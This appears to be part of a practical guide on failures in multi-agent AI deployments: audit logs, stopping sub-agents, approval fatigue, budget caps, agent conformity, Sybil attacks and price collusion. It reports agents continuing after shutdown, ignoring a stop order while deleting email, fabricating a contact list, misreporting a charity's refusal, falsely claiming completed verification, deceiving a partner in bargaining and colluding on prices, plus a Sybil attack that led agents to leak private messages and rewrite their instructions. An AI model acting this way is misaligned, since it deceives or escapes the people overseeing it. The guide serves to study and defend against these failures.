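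Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say that only the participating agents as a group can be said to have caused the outcome, which better logs won't change. An investigator can distinguish it from a missing record by asking what further evidence would settle the matter. If the answer is a specific item, such as the message the printing agent received on Tuesday, the record has a gap. If the investigator already knows what every agent read and did, and each action still looks reasonable, the harm was joint. In this example, the practice needed a person in charge of the three spare days.

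Identifying an agent may not reveal who is responsible for it, especially if it uses a shared login or serves the whole office. An early sign of this problem is that staff can't quickly say which running copy made a particular booking last week, whom the booking was for, and who owns that agent.

The remedy is to give each agent a named owner and each running copy its own identity. The logs also need a common task number so that people can link them. When a task crosses between firms, each firm can sign its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the firm to its account of an action but doesn't prove the action happened.

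Agents should not be able to alter these logs. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, and all three accepted a forged entry in their saved history as a message from the user. An agent's own transcript is therefore weak evidence of what happened. Joined logs bring together confidential material that the firm may have kept separate for good reason, so few people should be able to read them in full.

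### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work. One firm's sub-agent kept booking a room for 13 weeks after the firm had shut down the agent supervising it.

Some systems keep sub-agents running on purpose. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program owns the sessions of the main agent and its sub-agents, so the sessions continue when the user disconnects. This is useful for overnight jobs, but a user who closes the window may believe that everything has stopped.

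Software can report that it has stopped a task while the program keeps running. Li and colleagues found that this could happen when the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the program instead of the program itself. They tested whether this failure could happen but did not measure how often it does. One of the three coding agents stopped its tasks precisely.

A firm may first notice the problem when charges arrive from a finished project.

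*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a fuller shutdown for environments where people test agents. The system records all the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and keeps this record out of the agents' reach. To stop the work, a controller cancels running and waiting tasks, turns off schedules and revokes access. A program might be set to start a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent, so the controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. A separate verifier then checks for programs still running, tasks still waiting and access that still works.

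If the record is incomplete, the firm may have to stop unrelated work too. Expiry times are a useful fallback because they work even when nobody remembers the sub-agent exists. If the room-booking helper's login had lapsed after a week unless its owner renewed it, the practice would have lost about £80 instead of £1,040. The helper must not be able to renew its own login. Short expiry times can interrupt legitimate long jobs, so the owner needs a warning before the login expires.

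Caps limit the damage from sub-agents that nobody stops, but a cap should specify whether it applies to each agent or to the whole system. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, sets default limits of five concurrent sub-agents and three levels of nesting. If limits like these allowed five sub-agents for each agent rather than five in total, three levels would permit 155 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125).

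### When approval becomes a formality

In the tests behind its updated taxonomy, Microsoft's red team exploited the bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure. The team wore reviewers down with repeated requests, took advantage of systems that did not reliably ask for approval, and reached harmful results through steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft gives no success rates, so the finding doesn't show how often approval fails in ordinary work.

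Approval can also fail without an attacker. People tend to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, which is known as automation bias. They also tire of repeated approval requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of these seven, yet reported a high sense of control. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved and many users would probably welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32 per cent, but the remaining actions included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

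Another group received about 11 requests instead of 18 but was no more careful. These people had set rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the agent ask them for approval, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. Because their rules affected which requests they saw, the comparison can't show that fewer requests made them less careful.

What a request shows also matters. Suppose a user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. An agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests of this kind, mixed with legitimate ones, and recorded 960 decisions:

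| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The evidence that people need more than a short description is fairly strong. The evidence that the statement of consequences works better than the log is weaker, because the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero and the analysis was not preregistered. When the danger depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

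Reports from actual use suggest that many people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed in 105. In 80 of these, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request contained too little information for them to judge it. People who switch off approval might otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

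A long run of approvals is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A firm shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because someone has approved its actions many times.

Microsoft recommends splitting compound actions before asking for approval, and basing the summary shown to the approver on the actual tool calls because the agent's own description may be misleading. Fixed rules should determine when approval is needed, with stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. The firm running the agents should also watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

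Splitting an action can hide its purpose, though. Copying the invoices and emailing the auditor may each look harmless, so the reviewer needs to see both the separate actions and their combined effect. Software has to work out that effect, and it will miss some cases. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2 per cent of violations in a separate test.

Early signs that reviewers are approving requests without properly checking them are decisions made within a few seconds, a growing queue and months without a refusal. A lack of refusals could also mean that the agents' requests were all reasonable. Planting errors in some requests and seeing whether reviewers catch them can help distinguish the two.

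### How much one reviewer can examine

Suppose 20 agents each ask for six approvals an hour, or 120 in total. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request can handle 30 an hour, so the firm would need four reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have only 30 seconds per request. The volunteers took slightly longer than that with the combined statement and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they had only 12 decisions to make.

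The firm can reduce the load by sorting requests by impact first. If 15 per cent are high-impact, one reviewer can examine those 18 requests in 36 minutes, provided the sorting is right.

Yan's tests of a classifier give some idea of what happens when it is wrong. The classifier sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4 per cent that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. The test set included many ambiguous tools, and sorting requests by impact is a different task, so the table uses these rates only as an illustration:

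| Sorting | Requests sent to the reviewer per hour | Time needed | High-impact requests missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 18 | 36 minutes | 0 |
| 14% missed, 4% wrongly stopped | 19.6 | 39 minutes | 2.5 |
| Uncertain cases also sent to the reviewer | 23.2 | 46 minutes | 2 |

With the middle set of rates, the reviewer has only slightly more work than with perfect sorting and may not notice a problem. But about 20 high-impact requests go through without review in an eight-hour day.

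The reviewer still has time for about ten more requests an hour. A random sample of that size from the requests marked low-impact would include only about one in ten of the missed requests, which offers little protection. Over a 40-hour week, though, the reviewer would find about ten missed requests, enough to show that the sorting needs work.

Sorting requests one at a time also misses harm that builds up across them. If the firm treats anything below £100 as low-impact, an agent can book twelve rooms at £90 each without review. The rules should therefore apply to running totals as well as single amounts. Reid and colleagues suggest that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, unfamiliar or uncertain.

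Averages also hide busy periods. If all 18 high-impact requests arrive together, the last waits 34 minutes before anyone opens it. Reid and colleagues recommend that a firm slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds a set limit. Requests that run out of time should lapse, because otherwise some would go ahead without review during busy periods.

### Runaway cost

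Agents can exhaust a budget by repeating work, even when each repetition looks reasonable. Suppose an agent asks a sub-agent for a document, the sub-agent asks a second sub-agent, and the second calls a service that is down. If each of the three agents tries three times before giving up, the service receives 27 calls (3 × 3 × 3), although the first agent has made only three attempts.

A shared mistake can keep several agents busy for much longer. Reid and colleagues report that in the 2025 AI Village experiment with the invented contact list, four agents searched for the list over four days. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. A limit on repeated calls might not have helped, because the agents could keep finding new places to look.

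Cost per finished task is a better early sign of waste than total spending, which also rises when a firm does more useful work. If the firm pays twice as much per completed booking as it did last month, somebody should look for repeated calls or for agents sending the same task back and forth.

Li and colleagues compared agents with ordinary operating systems and found that the agents largely lacked quotas on resources. They propose capping spending with a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for. The budget would stop a task before it empties the account.

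*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system of agents for long research questions, combines several limits. It has a total time budget and can start at most 16 sub-agents over its lifetime. The main agent can take 1,200 turns and each sub-agent 200, so the system should take at most about 4,400 turns (1,200 + 16 × 200). The lifetime limit matters because a limit on concurrent sub-agents alone would let the main agent keep replacing those that finished.

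A budget cap should cover a task together with all its sub-agents, since separate budgets can add up to far more than anyone intended. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, such as a room booked but nobody invited. *ArcticSwarm* sets a deadline before the final one, after which the main agent can't create new tasks, so that there is time to finish existing ones. A firm could do the same with money, for example by refusing new work once 80 per cent of the budget is spent and keeping the rest to complete or cancel what has already started.

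### Commitments that only the other side can undo

A firm can't undo a commitment to another firm on its own, so it has to catch mistakes before the deal is binding. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, somebody realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

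Lu notes that shutdown has the same limitation, because it can stop only what the operator controls. Stopping Leah's agent won't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted.

Staged commitments give people time to catch a mistake. Suppose Leah's agent wants to order a £6,000 site survey. It first asks the surveyor to hold a date and price for a day without obligation. Both firms' agents then enter the agreed terms in the same fixed fields, and software compares the entries and checks the order against the practice's current spending limit. The order becomes binding two hours later. Until then, either firm can cancel, and the surveyor sends nobody to the site.

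The surveyor has to agree to this arrangement and may charge for holding the date. The practice might also lose the slot to a customer who commits at once. For a £40 order, the delay probably isn't worth it. The waiting period helps only if a person or a program checks the order during it.

When disclosing data, however, the pause has to come before the data leaves the firm, because the disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read, for example, a client list.

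Cancellation fees and frequent requests to undo orders are signs that agents commit too early. Some irreversible actions produce neither, so the firm should also list the binding actions its agents can take in a single step. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each approval request whether the user could recover from the action. That would help a reviewer distinguish a draft order from a binding one, even if both have a "submit" button.

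### Authority to stop work

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse the request on the screen can't do much about an agent causing damage elsewhere. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access, roll back staged actions or switch to manual work. The firm should decide beforehand who has this authority at night, and tell everyone who holds it that they can use it in an emergency without a manager's permission.

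An agent may keep acting after it is told to stop, so the stop control has to work outside the model, by halting the program or revoking its login. Yan cites an incident in which a safety researcher had instructed a single agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

Restarting agents needs as much care as stopping them. Lu recommends checking the configuration and any saved state first, because a stored instruction or schedule could start the same work again. If the practice stopped its agents because of a mistaken order, it should find out whether the supplier has cancelled that order before letting an agent place another.

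## Social failures: false agreement and manipulated reputation

A firm whose reviewers can't read every request may ask several agents the same question and follow the majority. Leah's practice did this when it chose a scaffolding firm, and all three agents recommended one whose insurance had lapsed. Agents can agree on a wrong answer because similar models make the same mistake without seeing each other's work, or because an agent abandons its own answer when the others seem to agree on a different one. The first cause is technical and the second is social, but someone who sees only the votes can't tell which occurred.

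### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose five agents check whether a contractor's insurance is valid. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

(There are ten ways to pick which three agents are right, and five ways to pick which four.) If the agents always err together, the vote is worth no more than one agent's answer, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. If they act as one in half the cases and independently in the other half, the result is halfway between:

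0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.87

Dependence has a stranger effect on unanimous votes:

| How the five agents err | Majority is right | Unanimous votes that are right | Split votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 99.9% | 91% |
| As one in half the cases | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| Always together | 80% | 80% | No split votes |

In the middle row, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a split one, because three-quarters of the unanimous votes come from cases where the five agents acted as a single agent. Real agents also agree when a question is easy, which this model leaves out, so unanimity isn't a bad sign in itself. But a firm that skips its other checks whenever all five agree may be skipping them in the cases that most need checking.

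### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

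Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A firm that buys the best model from each of two rival suppliers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected. The 60 per cent figure can't be used directly in the voting calculation because it describes only the questions that both models got wrong. The value of a vote also depends on how often both models get the same question wrong.

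*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but correct models were often outvoted. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

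Agents are also less reliable at checking each other's work when they tend to make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

### When agents give up correct answers

Researchers measure deference by having a model answer a question alone, then asking it again after showing it other agents' answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) did this with reasoning questions and six scripted agents. When all six gave the same wrong answer, five representative models got wrong an average of 23.5 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. If the six had given correct answers in earlier rounds, the figure rose to 31.3 per cent.

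A bad reputation can mislead agents as much as a good one. The largest loss, 47.2 per cent, came when the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The models rejected an answer they had been able to reach on their own, apparently because it now came from the six.

Asking an agent whether it copied other agents is a poor test of conformity. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which they had conformed to the group. One of them, Qwen2-72B, denied any influence in 253 of 260 cases.

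Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that models conform more when more agents give the same answer, and that initially less confident models also conform more. In a test of one model, wrong answers spread randomly across the options did little harm, which suggests that the apparent agreement caused the damage. The models tested were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and are now old.

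Newer models still give in to a wrong majority. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, the latest from 2026, against four scripted agents that agreed on a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer on 22.8 per cent of the general knowledge questions they had answered correctly alone. The figure was 54.8 per cent for hard science questions and 71 per cent for short factual questions without answer options. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. The models were more likely to have known the general knowledge answers they kept when one agent disagreed, but they still changed 14.7 per cent of those when four agents disagreed.

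Models deferred most when they could not check the answer themselves. In the factual test, they abandoned answers that were numbers or dates more often than answers that were people's names. This matters because much of what working agents pass to each other is prices, dates and reference numbers.

Agents can also follow a crowd without receiving any messages from it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents one after another to choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and say which they would recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. These counts shifted the choices of all 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the songs were also sorted by count, for every model the choices of the first 30 of 720 agents predicted later popularity better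 than the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

Models designed to reason before answering herded less, and with the ordered list, GPT-5 was close to the human participants in an older experiment of the same kind. The result shows that a rating built from agents' votes can depend heavily on who voted first. It doesn't show that agents would get facts wrong in this way, because there is no correct taste in songs.

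### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village experiment shows deference outside a question-and-answer test. Its agents wasted days looking for an invented contact list. In 2025 the organisers let four agents choose their own goal, and the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They ran for two hours a day, each with its own computer, and shared a group chat.

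According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented the list of 93 people, and Sonnet created the empty file after o3 told it to look up the list. Opus eventually rebuilt the list from its own mailbox. The new version contained the agents themselves and the helpdesk.

More apparent evidence accumulated as the search went on. According to AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, whose AI-written summary may contain errors, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. An organiser told the agents that one of them had probably made up the responses and that they had all then saved the claim to memory. By then, each agent could find the claim in its own notes, where it looked like something the agent already knew.

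The failure occurred even though the agents used models from three companies. Using different models can help when each checks a claim separately, because they may detect different problems, but here all the agents were working from the same false note. AI Digest observes that o3 made things up unusually often, while the other models tended to accept claims without checking them and write them down.

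In a later case from the same experiment, an agent repeated a false claim despite having the correct information. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents promoting a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim. Heifer International, a charity, turned the tool down in replies to two of the agents. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until another agent wrote that the charity had fully adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received the other refusal, read it correctly. Its notes contained both the refusal and the claim of validation, but it later told people that the charity had validated the tool.

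These are only two anecdotes about models that have since been replaced, so they can't establish how common the problem is now, but they show how a claim can persist when the evidence against it is already in an agent's memory.

### A false accusation and three false witnesses

Nobody was trying to deceive the agents in those cases. Microsoft Research also tried to create false agreement deliberately, on the internal platform where it tested self-spreading messages. In the first test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post in the public forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to comment and vote for the post. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the accusation. Other agents invented details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions.

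One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so the accusation was backed by the reputation of an agent whose owner had neither written nor approved it. Because the platform took some tools away from agents with low scores, such a campaign could also stop its target from working. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether that happened.

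The second test was a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the standard registration process. Each account contacted the same agent, in different wording, about an audit that didn't exist. Each also named the other two as colleagues who could confirm the story, so an agent that asked them for confirmation would be asking the same attacker.

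Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied by naming five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarizing each conversation, and giving message counts and times. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the attack could continue to affect it after the conversation ended. A third reported completing the verification, but the system's logs showed it had not.

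Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", which fairly summarizes the voting arithmetic. Another agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data, began regularly warning the others about suspicious content. These warnings and a different agent's privacy manifesto entered the other agents' shared context and began to influence their responses.

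Relying on this behaviour would be unwise because only a few agents showed it. The false accusation was also a warning about suspicious behaviour, and the same kind of votes helped it spread through the same forum.

### Keeping answers independent

The easiest way to limit deference is to collect each agent's first answer privately. When Leah's practice next compares scaffolding firms, each agent can write to its own file, and ordinary code can open the files once all the answers are in. This fails if the agents can read each other's work through another link, and it does nothing about mistakes their models share.

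Private answers also prevent agents from correcting each other. Hussain and Nielbo took general knowledge questions that models had got wrong alone and showed the models a unanimous correct answer. The models adopted it about 60 per cent of the time. A firm can still get some of this correction by recording the agents' first answers and then letting them exchange evidence in a second round. If the vote moves from 3–2 to 5–0, the firm should treat it as 3–2 unless somebody can point to the new evidence that changed it.

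Telling agents to be independent is of limited use. Hussain and Nielbo tried several such instructions, and every one that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less willing to accept correct answers from others. The strongest published method, which asks a model to double-check its answer, raised the share of correct general knowledge answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of useful corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

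Asking a model to work through the question before committing to an answer improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. It made no clear difference to questions that depended on memory. Agents can work out by reasoning whether a scaffold will bear a load, but not whether a firm renewed its insurance last month.

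Appointing one agent to disagree is a doubtful remedy for conformity. Zhu and colleagues found that an extra agent with a different wrong answer reduced conformity, especially in the models that conformed most. Hussain and Nielbo found no clear benefit in a larger set of mostly newer models. A dissenter with the right answer did reduce conformity, by 7.5 points on general knowledge, but a firm can't ensure that the agent it appoints will be right.

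Using different models is worthwhile if the firm measures how often they are wrong on the same cases. It can do this by running the candidates on a few hundred past cases with known answers. Two models from one supplier might share fewer errors than two from rival suppliers. A mixture of models costs more to maintain, and adding a much weaker model for variety can make the vote less accurate.

In mixed groups, a model's agreement with a wrong answer can also depend on whether its peers are labelled as members of its own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers, and the models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 16.7 per cent when labels placed the peers in the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when labels placed them in another group. The groups were arbitrary colours, model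 families, or AI versus human.

When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, a single correct dissenter from another group raised the rate to 21.4 per cent. A firm that adds one agent from a different supplier to catch errors might therefore find that the other agents resist its corrections. The obvious precaution is to remove names and model labels before agents see each other's answers. Asking the models to reason step by step also halved the basic rate and removed most of the effect of the labels.

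### Tracing claims to evidence

Votes become more useful if the firm counts independent sources instead of agents. Suppose four agents recommend a scaffolding contractor and one advises against it. The four all read the same trade directory, which lists the contractor as insured, while the fifth found an expired certificate. The vote is four to one, but there is only one source on each side, and the certificate is the better source. In the forum thread, counting commenters instead of comments would have reduced the total from 299 to 42. Counting only agents with real evidence would have reduced it to zero, because the attacker had invented the claim.

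Software can group answers that cite the same page, but it may not detect that the information on two pages was copied from a third. It is safer to ask for different kinds of evidence, such as a certificate from the insurer and an entry in a public register.

Each shared file should carry a record of who created it, at whose request, and on what evidence. The record for the 93-person list would have shown that Sonnet created the file on o3's instruction, and that the file had no source and no entries. The surrounding software should write this record, for the same reason it should write the labels on untrusted text.

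A record helps only if something acts on it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the charity's refusal in its notes and still repeated the opposite, so a label alone could have as little effect on how a claim is used. Ordinary code can do more, for example by blocking any outgoing message that cites a customer or partner without a link to that party's own words. This would have stopped most of the agents' claims about the charity, but also some true claims that nobody had documented.

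At least one check on any important fact should go outside the network. The firm has to choose whom to ask, because in the Sybil attack the attacker supplied the witnesses. An agent or a person should confirm an audit using contact details that the firm already holds, and confirm insurance with the insurer. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up an answer to work better than reasoning when a model can't derive the answer, but they haven't tested this. Outside checks take time and sometimes cost money, so a firm will probably reserve them for steps that it can't easily reverse.

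The AI Village search continued despite repeated corrections. Whoever corrects a false claim should therefore also remove it or mark it as false in every agent's saved notes and in the shared files. Otherwise, the agents may find it again the next day.

### Limiting what reputation can unlock

Reputation can help an agent decide whom to ask for a quote, since a poor choice there does little harm. It should not determine who may read client files or spend money, or whose tools the platform takes away. If it does, an attacker who manipulates the votes behind it can control those decisions. Leah's agent could use a supplier's rating to choose between three surveyors, but it should still need the practice's permission to send any of them a drawing.

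This rule slows the response when an agent really is attacking others. Their complaints may be the first sign of the attack, and waiting for proof could allow more harm. A reasonable compromise is to let complaints trigger a short suspension of the agent's riskiest actions and an urgent review by a person, who can lift the suspension. An attacker could still use false complaints to cause brief interruptions, so repeated complaints from the same accounts should count for less.

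Hiding the running total until an agent has given its own rating would reduce the advantage of early votes. Microsoft Research also recommends checking whether witnesses are independent and building agents that don't believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it. It didn't measure how well any of its proposals work. Independence checks can look for accounts that registered together or always vote alike, but a patient attacker can avoid both patterns. Only the platform or another shared service can prove that accounts have different owners. Until an agent has that proof, it should treat three unknown accounts that confirm each other's story as one witness.

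## Social failures: conflicting interests and harm to outsiders

Better evidence doesn't help when every agent already has the facts right but their principals want different things. Suppose two firms near Omar's site hire out lifting platforms, and each has an agent that sets its daily price to try to earn the firm as much as possible. If both prices settle well above the competitive level, both firms will be pleased with their agents, and Omar's firm will pay more.

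### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose a platform costs its owner £100 a day to provide, and each firm can charge either £130 or £150. Customers need 100 days of hire a month and go to the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices match. The table shows each firm's monthly profit, with the first firm's profit first:

| | Second firm charges £150 | Second firm charges £130 |
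|---|---|---|
| First firm charges £150 | £2,500 and £2,500 | £0 and £3,000 |
| First firm charges £130 | £3,000 and £0 | £1,500 and £1,500 |

In a single month, each firm earns more by charging £130, whatever the other does. So both charge £130 and earn £1,500 each, although each would have earned £2,500 if both had charged the higher price.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each agent charges £150 for as long as the other does, but switches to £130 for good once the other has undercut it. Undercutting then gains £500 in the first month and loses £1,000 in every later month. If p is the chance that the market continues for another month, keeping the high price pays when:

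2,500 ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 3,000 + 1,500p ÷ (1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/3

Two pricing agents can collude without exchanging messages, because each can see the other's price and respond to it. Economists call this tacit collusion.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. With three firms, each earns only £1,667 a month at the high price but can still take £3,000 by undercutting, so p has to be at least 2/3. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments with people confirm this effect, but that most research on pricing algorithms covers only two sellers.

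In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish and colleagues, agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market without any instruction to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examined how well such behaviour survives when the agents differ, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1 and set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Prices settled 22 per cent above the competitive level when the agents were alike, but only 10 per cent above when one was less patient than the other. An impatient agent finds undercutting more attractive because it gives less weight to the losses that follow.

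Language models don't always collude. In a two-seller simulation run by Keystone, a consultancy, prices fell to the competitive level. Keystone used the same demand settings as Fish and colleagues and did eight runs each with GPT-4o and o3-mini. It calls its results small in scale.

Sellers that use the same model may need even less interaction to keep prices high. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers whose shared model tends to recommend high prices. This tendency affects both sellers at once, so neither loses customers to the other by following the advice.

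### The study of 15 group risks

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, used simulated tasks to look for 15 kinds of group failure. They ran most conditions between three and ten times. The models they name include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. These are some of the results:

| Task | Runs | Result |
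|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | 15 | High or rising prices in 4 |
| Three agents queue for cheap computing time | 6 | The first agent helped the third jump ahead of the second in 4 |
| Three agents divide up tasks with unequal rewards | 18 | At least one task left undone in 9 |
| Ten agents assess a false news story and another gives the verdict | 10 | Wrong verdict in 6 |
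| Agents choose a treatment after a "senior clinician" agent gives bad advice | 20 | Wrong in 0 of 10, but in 10 of 10 when later agents read that the clinician was highly experienced |

The pricing test is only weak evidence that sellers can collude without an agreement, because they could message each other. In one run they agreed openly. They all charged 15 from the first round, against a cost of 10, and one later proposed to "avoid any unnecessary competition".

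The sellers' instructions came in three versions, each tested in five runs. Prices were high or rising in one run with basic instructions, in none with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three with that advice and a patient persona. The difference between the last two versions could easily be chance. If three of those ten runs would have produced high or rising prices under either version, all three would fall under the same version one time in six.

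The news result doesn't clearly show conformity either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent giving the verdict followed a false majority. But in four of the six wrong verdicts, more agents had called the story fake than true, so in those cases the agent can't simply have been following the majority. The treatment result is much clearer, since one added description changed the outcome in every run.

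The study tested three kinds of safeguard. One was a change to the instructions, which told agents dividing up tasks that the whole project would fail if any task remained. Failures fell from three in six runs to one in six. Another was an $80 fee for moving a rival up the computing queue. When moves were free, the first and third agents tended to help each other finish and shut out the second. The fee made their alliance temporary and reduced these failures.

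The third safeguard was a mediator for agents with incompatible demands about a festival. All three mediated groups reached the required agreement score, compared with one of three groups without mediation. However, the mediator also gave the score. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also recommend auditing and rules against collusion, but they did not test either.

### Overused resources and simultaneous reactions

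Agents can exhaust a shared resource for the same reason that two sellers undercut each other. In another of the 15 tests, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between two and eight units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20 ÷ total)².

If all five agents request four units, each gets four. If one then requests eight, the total requested is 24, and that agent gets 5.6 units while the others get 2.8 each. If all five request eight, each gets only two. Yet whatever the others do, an agent gets more by requesting eight than by requesting less. When the researchers told the agents to put the shared limit first, overuse fell but didn't stop, which is unsurprising given how strongly the server's rule rewards large requests.

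Many agents can also overload a service without competing for a larger share, by reacting to the same event at the same time. Suppose a storm warning leads 120 agents to rebook cranes at eight o'clock, and the booking service can handle 30 requests a minute. It rejects the other 90 with an instruction to retry in ten minutes. They all retry together, 60 fail again, and the last agents get through at half past eight. If each of the 90 had waited a random time of up to ten minutes, about nine would have retried each minute and all would have got through by ten past.

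Agents built on similar models may be more likely to react alike. France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84 per cent of the AI agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). This doesn't mean that most agents have the same model or instructions. But Kim and colleagues found that models from one company share more errors than models from different companies, so a market with three main suppliers probably has less variety than one would expect from its number of agents.

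### Bargaining by deception

An agent can serve its principal by misleading a counterparty. In a simulation by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, one drone knew the value of every possible target, and a second drone had to rely on its messages. Both drones were instructed to put the team's score first and their own second. The first drone sent false values in all eight runs, and on average 56 per cent of the values it reported were wrong.

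The study shows one run in detail, but its columns for true and reported values seem to be swapped. With the columns as labelled, the lying drone scores 1 point and its partner 8. If the labels are swapped, the lying drone wins 8 to 4, which matches the study's written explanation.

An agent can also lose a negotiation by revealing too much. In a separate test, a supplier had costs of $70 and a buyer could pay up to $150. When the supplier knew the buyer's limit, it captured up to 68 per cent of the $80 difference, for a price of about $124. When it knew only that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the two almost never reached a deal. Knowing more about the other side can therefore hurt both parties if it makes one of them too stubborn.

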